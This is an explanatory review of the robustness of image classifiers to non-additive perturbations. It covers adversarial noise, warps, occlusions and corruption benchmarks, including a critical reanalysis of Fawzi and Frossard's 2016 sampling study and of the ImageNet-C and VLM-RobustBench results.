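# Robustness of deep networks to complex non-additive perturbations

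## Perturbations as operations on an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "whale" or "turtle". Its robustness is the degree to which the label stays the same when the picture changes in a way that should not matter. Most research on the robustness of deep neural networks, the many-layered trained functions behind modern classifiers, has dealt with small amounts of noise that an adversary adds to the pixels. Pictures in ordinary use also change in other ways. A branch hangs in front of a road sign, the light fades in the evening, a phone compresses a file, fog obscures the scene, or somebody swaps the background. Each of these is an operation on the image with its own settings, and it can change pixel values greatly while a person can still easily name the object. Researchers call these changes non-additive perturbations.

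### What a classifier computes

A network receives a colour photograph as an array of numbers from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, the array has 150,528 entries. The network passes these entries through successive layers of arithmetic to compute one score per class. Its prediction for an image x, written f(x), is the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm runs labelled images through the network and adjusts its internal weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that is high when the correct class scores badly.

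Developers usually judge a trained network by its error rate on new images from the same source as its training data. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) distinguishes this error rate from robustness and uses a toy problem to show why. Images in one class contain a vertical stripe, and images in the other contain a horizontal one. Every pixel is also brighter in the first class and darker in the second, by the same constant, which is too small to notice. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using only this difference, but an imperceptible shift in overall brightness then reverses its answers. A classifier that uses the direction of the stripe has the same perfect test score and is much more robust. Fawzi and colleagues suspected that deep networks resemble the linear classifier, in that they may separate classes by proxies that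 happen to work on the test set.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

The definition of robustness that Fawzi and colleagues gave covers any kind of change. A perturbation operator T_r turns an image x into a changed image T_r(x), under the control of parameters r. For a rotation, r is an angle; for a darkening it is a factor; for a black patch it holds a position and a size. The investigator fixes a set of admissible parameters and a measure of their size, ‖r‖. The robustness of the network at x is then the size of the smallest admissible r for which

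f(T_r(x)) ≠ f(x),

and the average of this size over many images is the robustness of the network as a whole. A larger value is better, since it takes a bigger change to alter the answer.

Perturbation operators can have different units, such as degrees for one and a fraction of the light for another, so comparing their values requires the investigator to choose a common measure. For geometric warps (rotations, shifts and changes of scale), Fawzi and colleagues describe a measure based on the shortest path from the original image to the changed one through the set of all warped versions. It is harder to say what measure would put a covered corner and fog on the same scale.

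The definition also ignores how a person would label the image. It compares the network's predictions before and after the perturbation, so it measures stability, and a network that mislabelled the original image can still score well. Nothing in the definition prevents the smallest r from turning the object into something else, in which case the network should change its prediction. Studies therefore need a separate requirement of label preservation, meaning that a person would still give the changed image its original label. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, include this requirement in their definition, calling a perturbation adversarial only if the true label stays the same and the network misclassifies the changed image.

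Noise on the pixels is the simplest case. The operator is addition,

T_r(x) = x + r,

where r is an array the same size as the image and every entry is free. The usual measure of its size is an Lp norm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. A limit on the norm is a budget. A common one is 8/255 in L∞, which lets every entry move by eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for limiting the largest change: an 8-bit file discards anything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no business responding to differences that the file cannot hold. A budget of eight steps goes well beyond that argument, and its justification is the belief that people will not notice.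 Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, accordingly treats the norm as a stand-in for perceptibility, and concedes that perceptibility is subjective.

Early results with additive noise shaped later research in the field. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) searched for the smallest addition that would make a network misclassify an image. It found one that was hard to see for every sample, on every network studied. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) included tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It divided the L2 norm of the smallest change its algorithm could find by the L2 norm of the image. The average ratio was 0.0027 for the network CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet. The 2017 survey described such perturbations as about 100 times smaller than the typical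 norm of natural images, while *DeepFool* gave a figure of 1000. The measured ratios correspond to about 370 and 530, so the survey's figure is the more cautious one.

Theorists are still studying small adversarial perturbations more than a decade after the first report, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Muthukumar and colleagues report that progress on RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under noise of bounded Lp norm, has levelled off in recent years.

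### What "non-additive" describes

Any changed image equals the original plus a difference, since T_r(x) = x + (T_r(x) − x). Fog over a street scene, for example, can be described as a value added to each pixel. "Non-additive" therefore refers to how the investigator defines and limits the change. The limits apply to the parameters of an operation, not directly to the size of the resulting pixel differences.

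Darkening, for example, multiplies every entry of an image by a factor c. This is the operation's only parameter, and its natural budget is a range for c, say from 0.7 to 1.3. When c is 0.7, a white pixel falls from 1.0 to 0.7, a change about 9.6 times the common L∞ budget of 8/255. If the entries of a 224 by 224 colour image have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, the image has an L2 norm of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194, and the darkening has a norm of 30% of that, about 58. No perturbation within the 8/255 budget can exceed an L2 norm of about 12. By the ratio that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used, the darkening has a size of 0.3, over a hundred times their average for CaffeNet. Yet a person recognises the object in the darker picture at once.

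The additive budget permits patterns that no darkening can produce, because neighbouring pixels may move in opposite directions. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) consider an additive family that may change each entry of a greyscale image by up to ε₁, and a darkening family that may multiply the whole image by a factor within ε₂ of 1, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁. They prove that if the image has at least two pixels, and one of them is brighter than ε₁/ε₂ (about 0.1 for the two budgets above), then darkening followed by noise reaches images that neither family contains. The darkening moves the bright pixel past the noise limit, and the noise changes pixels by different factors, which darkening alone cannot do. A guarantee for one budget therefore does not imply a guarantee for the other, and experiments are needed to find out whether a network that resists one also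 resists the other.

Laidlaw and Feizi also claim that people don't notice a considerable darkening of a whole image, because it preserves the relations between edges and shading. This is a claim about human vision, but they measured visual difference with LPIPS, which is based on a neural network.

The norm of a perturbation can be large when an image's meaning is unchanged, and small when it changes. Muthukumar and colleagues applied Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change of saturation to a photograph of a rose hip, each with an L∞ norm of 240/255, nearly the whole range of brightness. The fruit is still a rose hip in all three images, but a fourth change with the same norm produced an image of another class. No threshold on the norm can separate the fourth change from the other three. If the threshold is 240/255, a perfectly robust network would have to classify the fourth image as a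 rose hip, and if it is any lower, the test excludes the three harmless changes. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives simpler examples. Shifting an image slightly produces a large Lp distance that people barely notice, while removing a few important edges can produce a small Lp distance that people notice easily.

Some researchers still let a perturbation change any pixel but replace the norm with another measure of its size. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits the perturbation by LPIPS, which compares a network's internal activations on the two images, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Muthukumar and colleagues object that such learned distances are themselves open to adversarial attack. Their own measure uses the directions from an image towards training images of other classes. For each direction,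 it computes how far the perturbation moves the image as a fraction of the distance at which the label would change. The norm is still the usual convention, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines an adversarial example by a norm and a radius, but notes that the norm ball is "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

A perturbation can also be described by the operation that produces it. Some operations imitate effects of photography and weather. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, generate fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which produces random cloud-like patterns, and use a different pattern for each image. Other operations change what the picture shows. Modas gives the example of a fish on a grass field, which a network may label a rabbit because of the grass. Fawzi and colleagues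 call variation of this kind a nuisance when it should not affect the answer, and two of them had already found in a 2016 study that networks were unstable under it.

| Perturbation | What the operation does | What the parameters hold |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Adds random values to the pixels | Strength of the noise |
| Adversarial noise | Adds values that a search has picked against a given network | Every entry of the array, within an Lp budget |
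| Geometric warp | Moves pixels to new positions | Angle, shift, scale |
| Occlusion | Covers a region | Position, size, shape and content of the cover |
| Colour and light | Maps colours to other colours, or re-lights the scene | A factor, a colour map, the position of a lamp |
| Compression | Discards fine detail to shrink the file | Quality setting |
| Weather | Blends in fog, snow or frost | Density and pattern |
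| Texture | Replaces surface pattern and keeps the shape | Choice and strength of the new pattern |
| Semantic edit | Changes a meaningful feature, such as the background | Settings of an editing program or generative model |

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and benchmarks usually group it with compression and weather. These benchmarks also include plain random noise at strengths far above the adversarial budgets.

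### Searching for the worst perturbation

An attacker with access to a network can use gradients to find harmful perturbations. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, while the attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gradient shows which direction to change each entry of the image to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every entry by the full budget ε in its harmful direction, in a single step. They argued that this works because networks behave in a largely linear way, so many tiny changes, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this step caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of the images.

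Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a version in many small steps, projected gradient descent, the standard tool:

1. Start at the image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every entry by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
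4. Return any entry that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

The same method works for an operation. The chain rule converts the gradient with respect to the pixels into a gradient with respect to the parameters r, the step changes the darkening factor or the fog pattern, and the projection returns r to its permitted range. This requires the operation to be differentiable, and not all operations are. Laidlaw and Feizi tried a colour space based on hue and saturation but preferred others, partly because the conversion from red, green and blue is difficult to differentiate.

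Projected gradient descent looks for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed size limit, so it measures the network's accuracy under perturbations of that size. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measures the distance to the nearest error by looking for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. It treats the network as linear near the current image, computes the shortest step to the class boundary, takes that step and repeats. It typically finished in fewer than three rounds.

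However, failing to find a perturbation that changes the network's answer does not prove that none exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient methods would do no better, but granted that isolated perturbations with higher loss might exist. Ruling these out requires a certificate, a proof that no perturbation in a stated family changes the network's answer on a given image.

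Adversarial training puts the search inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the algorithm searches for perturbations that raise the loss of the network as it currently stands, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, with their correct labels. The next batch needs a new search, because the weights have changed. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

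average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label, L the loss and S the set of permitted perturbations. For a non-additive family, T_r(x) takes the place of x + δ.

The method works on the noise it trains against. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same size as a control, the error stayed at 86.2% for one type of noise and 90.4% for the other, which suggests that the search helps and extra variety alone does not. Mądry and colleagues reached over 89% accuracy on digits against their strongest attacks, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Strictly, the protection covers only the set S, which Mądry and colleagues defined with L∞ budgets, leaving wider notions of similarity to later work. Training on larger perturbations can also make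 a network less robust, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found when they doubled and tripled theirs. They suspected that some of the enlarged perturbations had turned one digit into another.

### Average case and worst case

Drawing the parameters r at random estimates average-case robustness, the probability of a correct answer on a random image with random r. Searching over r estimates worst-case robustness, the share of images for which no r in the family produces a wrong answer. If one fog pattern in a hundred causes an error for every photograph in a test set, the network's average-case robustness to fog is 99% and its worst-case robustness is zero. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proves for perturbation distributions in general that worst-case robustness never exceeds average-case robustness. The average is more informative for a camera in ordinary weather, provided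 that the random patterns resemble real fog, while the worst case matters when somebody can choose the perturbation.

For additive noise, the gap between adversarial and random perturbations is very wide. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with adversarial noise whose standard deviation was about 0.06. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. The gap also grows with the number of pixels.

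Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast average-case performance on corruptions (random degradations such as blur, fog and compression) with worst-case performance on small additive noise. That contrast is useful, but it changes both the type of perturbation and whether it is drawn at random or found by search. If a network does well on fog and badly against projected gradient descent, either change may be the reason. To separate them, an experimenter also needs to test the network on random noise and on the worst fog that a search can find. How much a search adds to random sampling depends on the family of perturbations. Darkening has one parameter, so fifty evenly spaced values of c come close to an exhaustive test, but a fog pattern can vary from pixel to pixel, and a few hundred random patterns may all miss the one that makes the network fail.

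## The 2016 study that sampled warps and occlusions

Fawzi and colleagues wrote in their 2017 survey that deep networks are unstable to "other forms of complex perturbations", beyond noise and simple geometric changes. The only study they cited for this was *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, which two of them, Fawzi and Frossard, had presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2016. In its three experiments, Fawzi and Frossard stretched and tilted handwritten digits, warped photographs with ripples, and covered parts of faces with black rectangles. Only the third experiment tests a non-additive perturbation other than a geometric warp.

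The study also introduced two tools for any perturbation that has parameters: a score for average-case robustness, and a sampler that collects failures.

### Average confidence under a prior

The last layer of a classifier usually converts the class scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The number for class c, written p(c | x), is the network's confidence that image x belongs to that class. To measure robustness, the experimenter chooses a perturbation operator T_r and a prior p(r), which is a probability distribution over the operator's parameters r. The experimenter uses the prior to give more weight to the settings that matter, for example by making small occlusions more likely than large ones. The prior may differ from image to image.

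Fawzi and Frossard define the robustness of a network at an image x with true label ℓ as

μ(x) = average over r drawn from p(r) of [ p(ℓ | T_r(x)) ],

and the robustness of the network as a whole, ρ, as the average of μ(x) over images. Both lie between 0 and 1. To estimate them, the experimenter takes M images, draws N settings of r for each, and averages the NM confidences.

Unlike the smallest change that alters the answer, this score uses a prior instead of a measure of perturbation size, so the same network can score well under one prior and badly under another. The score also depends on the true label, so a network that mislabels the original image scores badly even if the perturbation has no effect.

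The score averages the network's confidence in the true label, so networks with different error rates can get the same score. A network that gives the true label a confidence of 0.6 on every perturbed image scores 0.6 and makes no errors, since no other class can exceed 0.4. A network that is certain and right on 60% of the images, and certain and wrong on the rest, also scores 0.6 but has a 40% error rate.

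### How many images the estimate needs

Fawzi and Frossard offer a theorem about the error of the estimate. Let t be the error that the experimenter will tolerate and δ the tolerated chance of exceeding it. The estimate lies within t of the true ρ with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of images satisfies

M ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

When the prior is the same for every image, they claim that a weaker condition suffices, on the number of images times the number of draws:

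NM ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

The experiment on photographs used 200 images (M) with 100 draws each (N). At 95% confidence, the condition on M allows an error of about 0.096, while the condition on NM, with 20,000 confidence scores, allows only 0.0096. Fawzi and Frossard rely on the condition on NM when they advise that values of N and M around 100 give very accurate estimates, and their extended abstract gives only that condition.

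That condition is false in general. The proof in Fawzi and Frossard's supplement uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The proof treats all NM confidences as independent because the draws of r do not depend on the images. But the N confidences for one image all depend on that image. If the network misclassifies the unperturbed image, all N will tend to be low.

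For example, suppose a network gives the true label full confidence on half of all images and zero confidence on the other half, and that the perturbation changes nothing. The true ρ is 0.5. An experimenter who draws 20,000 perturbation settings for a single image satisfies the condition on NM for an error of 0.0096, but the estimate will always be either 0 or 1, which is wrong by 0.5.

This objection does not affect the condition on M. Its proof averages the N confidences for each image, then applies Hoeffding's inequality to the M averages, which are independent as long as the experimenter picks the images independently and makes fresh draws for each. Extra draws reduce the noise in each image's average, but they cannot make up for an unrepresentative set of images. As Fawzi and Frossard point out, the condition also does not depend on the number of parameters in r, so estimating an average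 over a warp with hundreds of parameters takes no more images than estimating one over a rotation.

### A random walk towards likely failures

A high average can hide failures, and the second tool looks for them. It draws settings with a probability proportional to

(1 − p(ℓ | T_r(x))) × p(r),

which is the network's confidence that the true label is wrong, multiplied by the prior probability of the setting. A setting comes up often if it is both damaging and likely. An extreme warp may be very damaging, but its low prior probability keeps it rare in the sample.

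Drawing directly from this distribution is difficult, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and nobody knows the total of the product over all settings. The Metropolis algorithm, a method from computational physics that dates from 1953, needs only the ratio of the product at two settings, so the total cancels. In Fawzi and Frossard's version it works as follows:

1. Start at a random setting r.
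2. Propose a new setting r′ by adding a small Gaussian step to r.
3. Run the network on T_r′(x), compute the product at r′ and divide it by the product at r.
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to r′. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay at r.
5. Record the current setting and return to step 2.

Over many rounds, the distribution of the recorded settings approaches the intended one. The walk uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients, so it can handle a hard-edged black rectangle as easily as a smooth warp.

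A cruder method draws settings from the prior and keeps each one with a probability equal to one minus the network's confidence in the true label. Fawzi and Frossard argue that their walk is much more efficient, which is convincing when failures are very rare or the prior is hard to sample. At an average confidence of 0.96, however, the crude method still keeps one draw in 25. Its samples are also independent, whereas successive steps of a walk resemble one another.

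The walk returns a varied collection of plausible failures, whereas projected gradient descent and *DeepFool* aim for a single extreme perturbation. Fawzi and Frossard suggest retraining the network on this collection, although they did not try this. The collection does not show how common failures are. For their figures, they discarded every sample that the network still classified correctly and picked at random from the rest, so every perturbed picture shows an error.

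### Digits under affine changes

The first experiment used MNIST digits and affine transformations, which shift, rotate, scale and shear an image according to six numbers. The prior was a Gaussian centred on no change. Fawzi and Frossard adjusted its shape to each image so that it penalised changes in appearance, so rotating a circle, for example, carries no penalty. They took the underlying shortest-path measure from their earlier paper *Manitest* (2015). A parameter α controlled the strength of the transformations, with values of 100 (mild), 50 (medium) and 10 (severe). The typical severe transformation is about 3.2 times as large as the typical mild one.

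Fawzi and Frossard trained a network with one hidden layer, CNN-1, and one with two, CNN-2, and modified each in three ways. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in one layer during training. For data augmentation, they slightly shifted a random 10% of the training images. A spatial transformer is an added network that estimates an affine transformation from the image and applies it before classification. They trained it with the shifted images. Each score comes from 1,000 images, with 1,000 draws per image.

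| Network | Score, mild | Score, medium | Score, severe | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-1 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 1.26% |
| CNN-1 with dropout | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.88% |
| CNN-1 with augmentation | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 1.04% |
| CNN-1 with spatial transformer | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.93% |
| CNN-2 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 1.16% |
| CNN-2 with dropout | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.68% |
| CNN-2 with augmentation | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 1.09% |
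| CNN-2 with spatial transformer | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.79% |

The clearest result is for dropout, which cut the test error of CNN-2 by about two fifths but left the robustness scores unchanged. This supports the distinction between accuracy and robustness that the survey later illustrated with striped images. Augmentation improved both accuracy and robustness compared with the plain networks. Fawzi and Frossard write that it lowered test accuracy while raising robustness, but their figures show this only in comparison with the dropout networks.

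The condition on M applies here, even by Fawzi and Frossard's own account, because the prior depends on the image. With 1,000 images, it allows an error of about 0.043 in each score. The gain from 0.36 to 0.53 with the spatial transformer is much larger than that, but the difference between 0.90 and 0.94 for the plain networks under mild changes is about the same size as the error. Fawzi and Frossard conclude that deeper networks are more robust. The plain networks' scores support this at all three strengths, but with a spatial transformer, the second hidden layer barely improves the score.

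Even the best network, CNN-2 with the spatial transformer, misclassified a 2 as a 7, an 8 or a 3 under small transformations found by the walk. Fawzi and Frossard judged such digits easy for a person to read, but they did not test people. Under severe changes, some of the fall to 0.53 may come from digits that nobody could read.

### Photographs under piecewise warps

For photographs, Fawzi and Frossard divided the image into cells and gave each cell its own affine transformation. They controlled the warp by moving regularly spaced points. The prior on these movements was a Gaussian centred on zero, with neighbouring points correlated so that nearby parts of the image moved together and the warp looked smooth. Four networks trained on ImageNet had average confidences of 0.62 to 0.68 on the warped images.

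From these and the other results, they concluded that state-of-the-art classifiers are "only mildly robust to standard nuisances". But they gave no score for the same photographs without warps. Classifiers of that period misclassified many ImageNet photographs anyway, so the score includes errors that the warps didn't cause. MatConvNet's *Pretrained models*, a documentation page for a software library, lists error rates for public versions of the four networks on the ImageNet validation images, which give a rough baseline.

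| Network | Average confidence under warps | Accuracy without warps |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-CNN-S | 0.62 | 63.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0.68 | 71.5% |
| VGG-19 | 0.68 | 71.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.67 | 65.8% |

The numbers are very close, although the columns measure different things and, according to MatConvNet, its GoogLeNet performs a little below expectation. If a network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the classes, its average confidence in the true label cannot exceed its accuracy. In that case, the warps lowered VGG-16's average confidence by at most about 0.035, before sampling error. Fawzi and Frossard do not report how well the probabilities match, so the true drop could be larger, but scores below 0.7 do not by themselves show that the warps had a large effect.

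Fawzi and Frossard also do not specify the size of the warps. They call them sufficiently small and show examples, but do not give the number of control points or the variance of the movements, so another experimenter could not reproduce the prior from their description.

Fawzi and Frossard read the low score of VGG-CNN-S as further evidence that depth helps, since the other three networks have many more layers. The gap is 0.05 or 0.06, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid error margin of 0.096 for 200 images. That margin is cautious, but a normal approximation with the largest possible variance still gives about 0.066 for each score. The comparison would be more precise if all four networks received the same 200 photographs, but the paper does not say whether they did. VGG-CNN-S is also the least accurate of the four on unwarped photographs, so its lower score may have nothing to do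 with warps.

The sampled failures are more informative than the scores. Warping changed the label of a white wolf to arctic fox or Samoyed, depending heavily on how it deformed the nose. It changed the label of a *Gyromitra* mushroom to hen, and Fawzi and Frossard remark that the warped picture did look like one. If so, a person might also relabel the image, and the network's new answer is not clearly a mistake. The lampshade is a clearer failure because the surrounding scene hardly changed, yet the networks variously labeled it a sea slug, a necklace, a soap dispenser or a goblet. Fawzi and Frossard suspect that the networks make too little use of context.

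### Faces behind black rectangles

The last experiment is the one that leaves the pixels in place and hides some of them. Its subject was VGG-Face, a face recognition network that had learned from photographs of 2,622 people. Three rectangles, each with four parameters for the positions of two opposite corners, set every pixel inside them to black. The prior was

p(r) ∝ exp(−O/σ²),

where O is the number of covered pixels and σ is 2000. The walk ran for 1,000 steps.

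Fawzi and Frossard intended this prior to penalise large occlusions, but the formula as printed barely penalises them. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition Against Image Degradations* (Grm, Štruc and colleagues, 2017) gives the input of VGG-Face as 224 by 224 pixels, so O cannot exceed 50,176. Since σ² is 4,000,000, an entirely black image is only 1.2% less probable than an untouched one. With such a flat prior, the corners would fall almost uniformly at random, and three rectangles would cover about 28% of the image on average. Yet Fawzi and Frossard describe the boxes that caused the errors as relatively small.

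A misprint seems the most likely explanation. For example, if the formula divided O by σ instead of σ², covering a tenth of the picture would be about twelve times less probable than covering nothing, which fits their description much better. Their supplement gives no further detail on the occlusion prior, so it is unclear which one they used.

Fawzi and Frossard report the results of this experiment only as labelled pictures. Boxes changed VGG-Face's prediction from Aamir Khan to Craig Robinson, and from Daniel Craig to Anna Gunn. The paper does not give the average confidence for VGG-Face, the number of faces tried, or the share of faces for which the walk found an error. The examples therefore show that such errors exist, but not how often they occur.

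Fawzi and Frossard also observed that a small box over the nose often changed the label, and took this as a sign that the nose is an important feature for the network. That inference needs to account for how often the boxes cover the nose by chance. The nose is near the middle of a centred portrait, and under the prior as printed, three random rectangles would cover the middle pixel 58% of the time, about twice as often as they would cover an average pixel.

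Karahan, Kılınç Yıldırım and colleagues provided better evidence on both points in *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?* (2016). They blacked out fixed parts of 3,143 faces, matched each face against a gallery of 4,249 people with one photograph per person, and counted how often each network's closest match was the right person. VGG-Face was right for 70.13% of the uncovered faces, but for only 37.03% with a black rectangle over the mouth, 20.70% with one over the nose, and 6.33% with one over the eyes and eyebrows. GoogLeNet, which they had adapted to faces, fell from 77.12% to 54.66%, 35.59% and 6.80% for the same three regions.

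So covering the nose does impair VGG-Face, and covering the region around the eyes impairs it more. The damage doesn't depend simply on how much of the face is covered. Blacking out everything below the nose left VGG-Face at 41.50%, slightly better than covering the mouth alone. Karahan and colleagues compared the network's internal features rather than its class probabilities, so their rates are not values of ρ. But they did not search for failures or select them, and their results are stronger evidence than the 2016 sampling experiment that occlusion disrupts VGG-Face.

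Like artificial rectangles, real sunglasses can cause trouble for face recognition. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition* (2016) describes a test on photographs of people wearing them. With one uncovered photograph per person to learn from, a classifier using VGG-Face's features did poorly compared with methods designed for occlusion. The suggested remedy was training on a large amount of data with covered faces.

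### The survey's comparison with additive noise

In their survey, Fawzi and colleagues compare these results with those for noise. They write that deep networks are unstable when an adversary may change every pixel freely, and are also not robust when the permitted changes are severely restricted. They cite four studies for the second claim. *Manitest* measured robustness to geometric transformations. Karianakis, Dong and Soatto (2016), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Current Convolutional Architectures' Ability to Manage Nuisance Location and Scale Variability*, examined the position and size of objects. The other two are the 2016 sampling study and a study of eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, so the only non-geometric evidence in the comparison comes from covered or decorated faces. The survey lists changes in illumination among the nuisances that a classifier should withstand,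 but describes no test of them.

Fawzi's doctoral thesis, *Robust image classification analysis and applications* (2016), makes the narrower claim that the same sampling work identifies "weak spots" of classifiers, and the experiments support that claim.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of measurement. The evidence of instability to additive noise comes from searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, while the warp scores are averages over random draws, so their additive counterpart is random noise. According to the survey, random noise must be about √d times larger than adversarial noise to change an answer, where d is the number of entries in the image. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that factor is roughly 388.

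The rectangles do come from a search, but it has only twelve parameters. A result from Fawzi and colleagues on restricted searches over noise allows a rough comparison. If an attacker can combine only m random directions, the smallest successful noise grows by a factor of about √(d/m), up to a constant. For twelve directions the factor is 112. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the smallest successful noise for CaffeNet averaged 0.0027 of the image's norm, which this factor raises to about 0.3. Blacking out 5% of an evenly bright picture changes it by about 0.22 of its norm. The two figures may be close by accident, since the networks differ and rectangles are not random directions. They do suggest that a small black box is a large perturbation by the standards of additive noise, and that an error behind one is less surprising than an error under invisible noise.

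A fair comparison would use one network, one set of images and one measure of success. Karahan and colleagues came close, since they also added random noise to the same faces. At the strongest noise levels (a standard deviation of 50 on the 255-step scale for Gaussian noise), the networks identified fewer than 6% of the faces, although Karahan and colleagues judged that people could still recognise them easily. A fixed black box over the eyes reduced VGG-Face's identification rate to 6.33%.

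## Benchmarks built from randomly drawn corruptions

Karahan and colleagues compared noise with black boxes, and a corruption benchmark extends that kind of comparison to many operations. Its designers fix the operations, their strengths and the test images, so other researchers can run any network on the same damaged pictures. The scores measure average-case robustness because the fog or noise in each picture is drawn at random.

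### ImageNet-C and its error score

Hendrycks and Dietterich published the best-known benchmark of this kind, ImageNet-C, in 2019. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, describe it as 75 visual corruptions related to noise, blur, weather and digital distortion. The number comes from 15 operations at five strengths each. Building such a benchmark takes four steps:

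1. Choose the operations. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightening) and four digital changes (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression).
2. Set several severities for each operation, from mild to heavy.
3. Apply every operation at every severity to the test set, in this case the ImageNet validation photographs.
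4. Run the network on the damaged images and normalise its error rates.

Elastic distortion is a geometric warp, despite its place in the digital group.

The normalisation allows for the fact that some operations are much harder than others at the chosen strengths. If E_f(c, s) is the error rate of network f under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE_c = [ sum over s of E_f(c, s) ] / [ sum over s of E_ref(c, s) ],

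where the reference network is AlexNet, from 2012. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE_c over all the operations, and a lower value is better. If a network misclassifies 40% of foggy images on average over the five severities, and AlexNet misclassifies 80%, the network's corruption error for fog is 50%.

A network can lower its mCE simply by making fewer errors on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images. By that measure, they found almost no change between AlexNet and the far more accurate ResNets.

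### Scene depth and unfamiliar corruptions

ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat surface, so its fog can lie as thickly over a nearby hand as over a distant hill. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, based their operations on the distance of each point from the camera. In the standard physical model of fog, a pixel with value x at distance d becomes

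x·e^(−kd) + A·(1 − e^(−kd)),

where k is the density of the fog and A its brightness. Nearby objects keep most of their contrast, and distant ones fade towards A. Depth values also allow a designer to keep one distance in focus while blurring the rest. Ordinary photographs have no depth values, but a second network can estimate them, and its mistakes then carry over into the fog.

A good score on ImageNet-C may also partly reflect training with data augmentation that happens to resemble the benchmark's corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that an augmentation helps most with corruptions that look like it. They assembled ImageNet-C-bar from ten operations that differ as much as possible from those in ImageNet-C, at strengths that gave an ordinary network about the same error rate on both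 sets. Several well-known augmentation methods helped less on the new set.

### Vision-language models in 133 settings

Recent benchmarks apply the same method to vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It uses 42 operations at three severities (low, mid and high) and seven operations with no strength setting, such as flipping the image, for a total of 133 settings. Each setting uses one random draw per image.

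The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which deals mainly with what is visible in a picture, and MMMU-Pro, which has university-level problems that come with an image. To limit costs, Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each collection, or 869 MMBench questions and 532 MMMU-Pro questions. Their main averages cover the nine models that answered directly. On clean images, these models answered between 85.3% and 90.7% of the MMBench questions correctly.

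The table gives the average loss of accuracy on MMBench in percentage points. Severity is high for every operation that has a strength setting, and some of the averages are computed from figures for the four families.

| Operation | Effect on the image | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, sixfold | Enlarges it by interpolation | 30.7 |
| Elastic distortion | Shifts pixels in irregular waves | 25.3 |
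| Zoom blur | Blurs outwards from the centre | 11.7 |
| Vertical flip | Turns it upside down | 10.3 |
| Solarisation | Inverts pixels above a brightness threshold | 10.3 |
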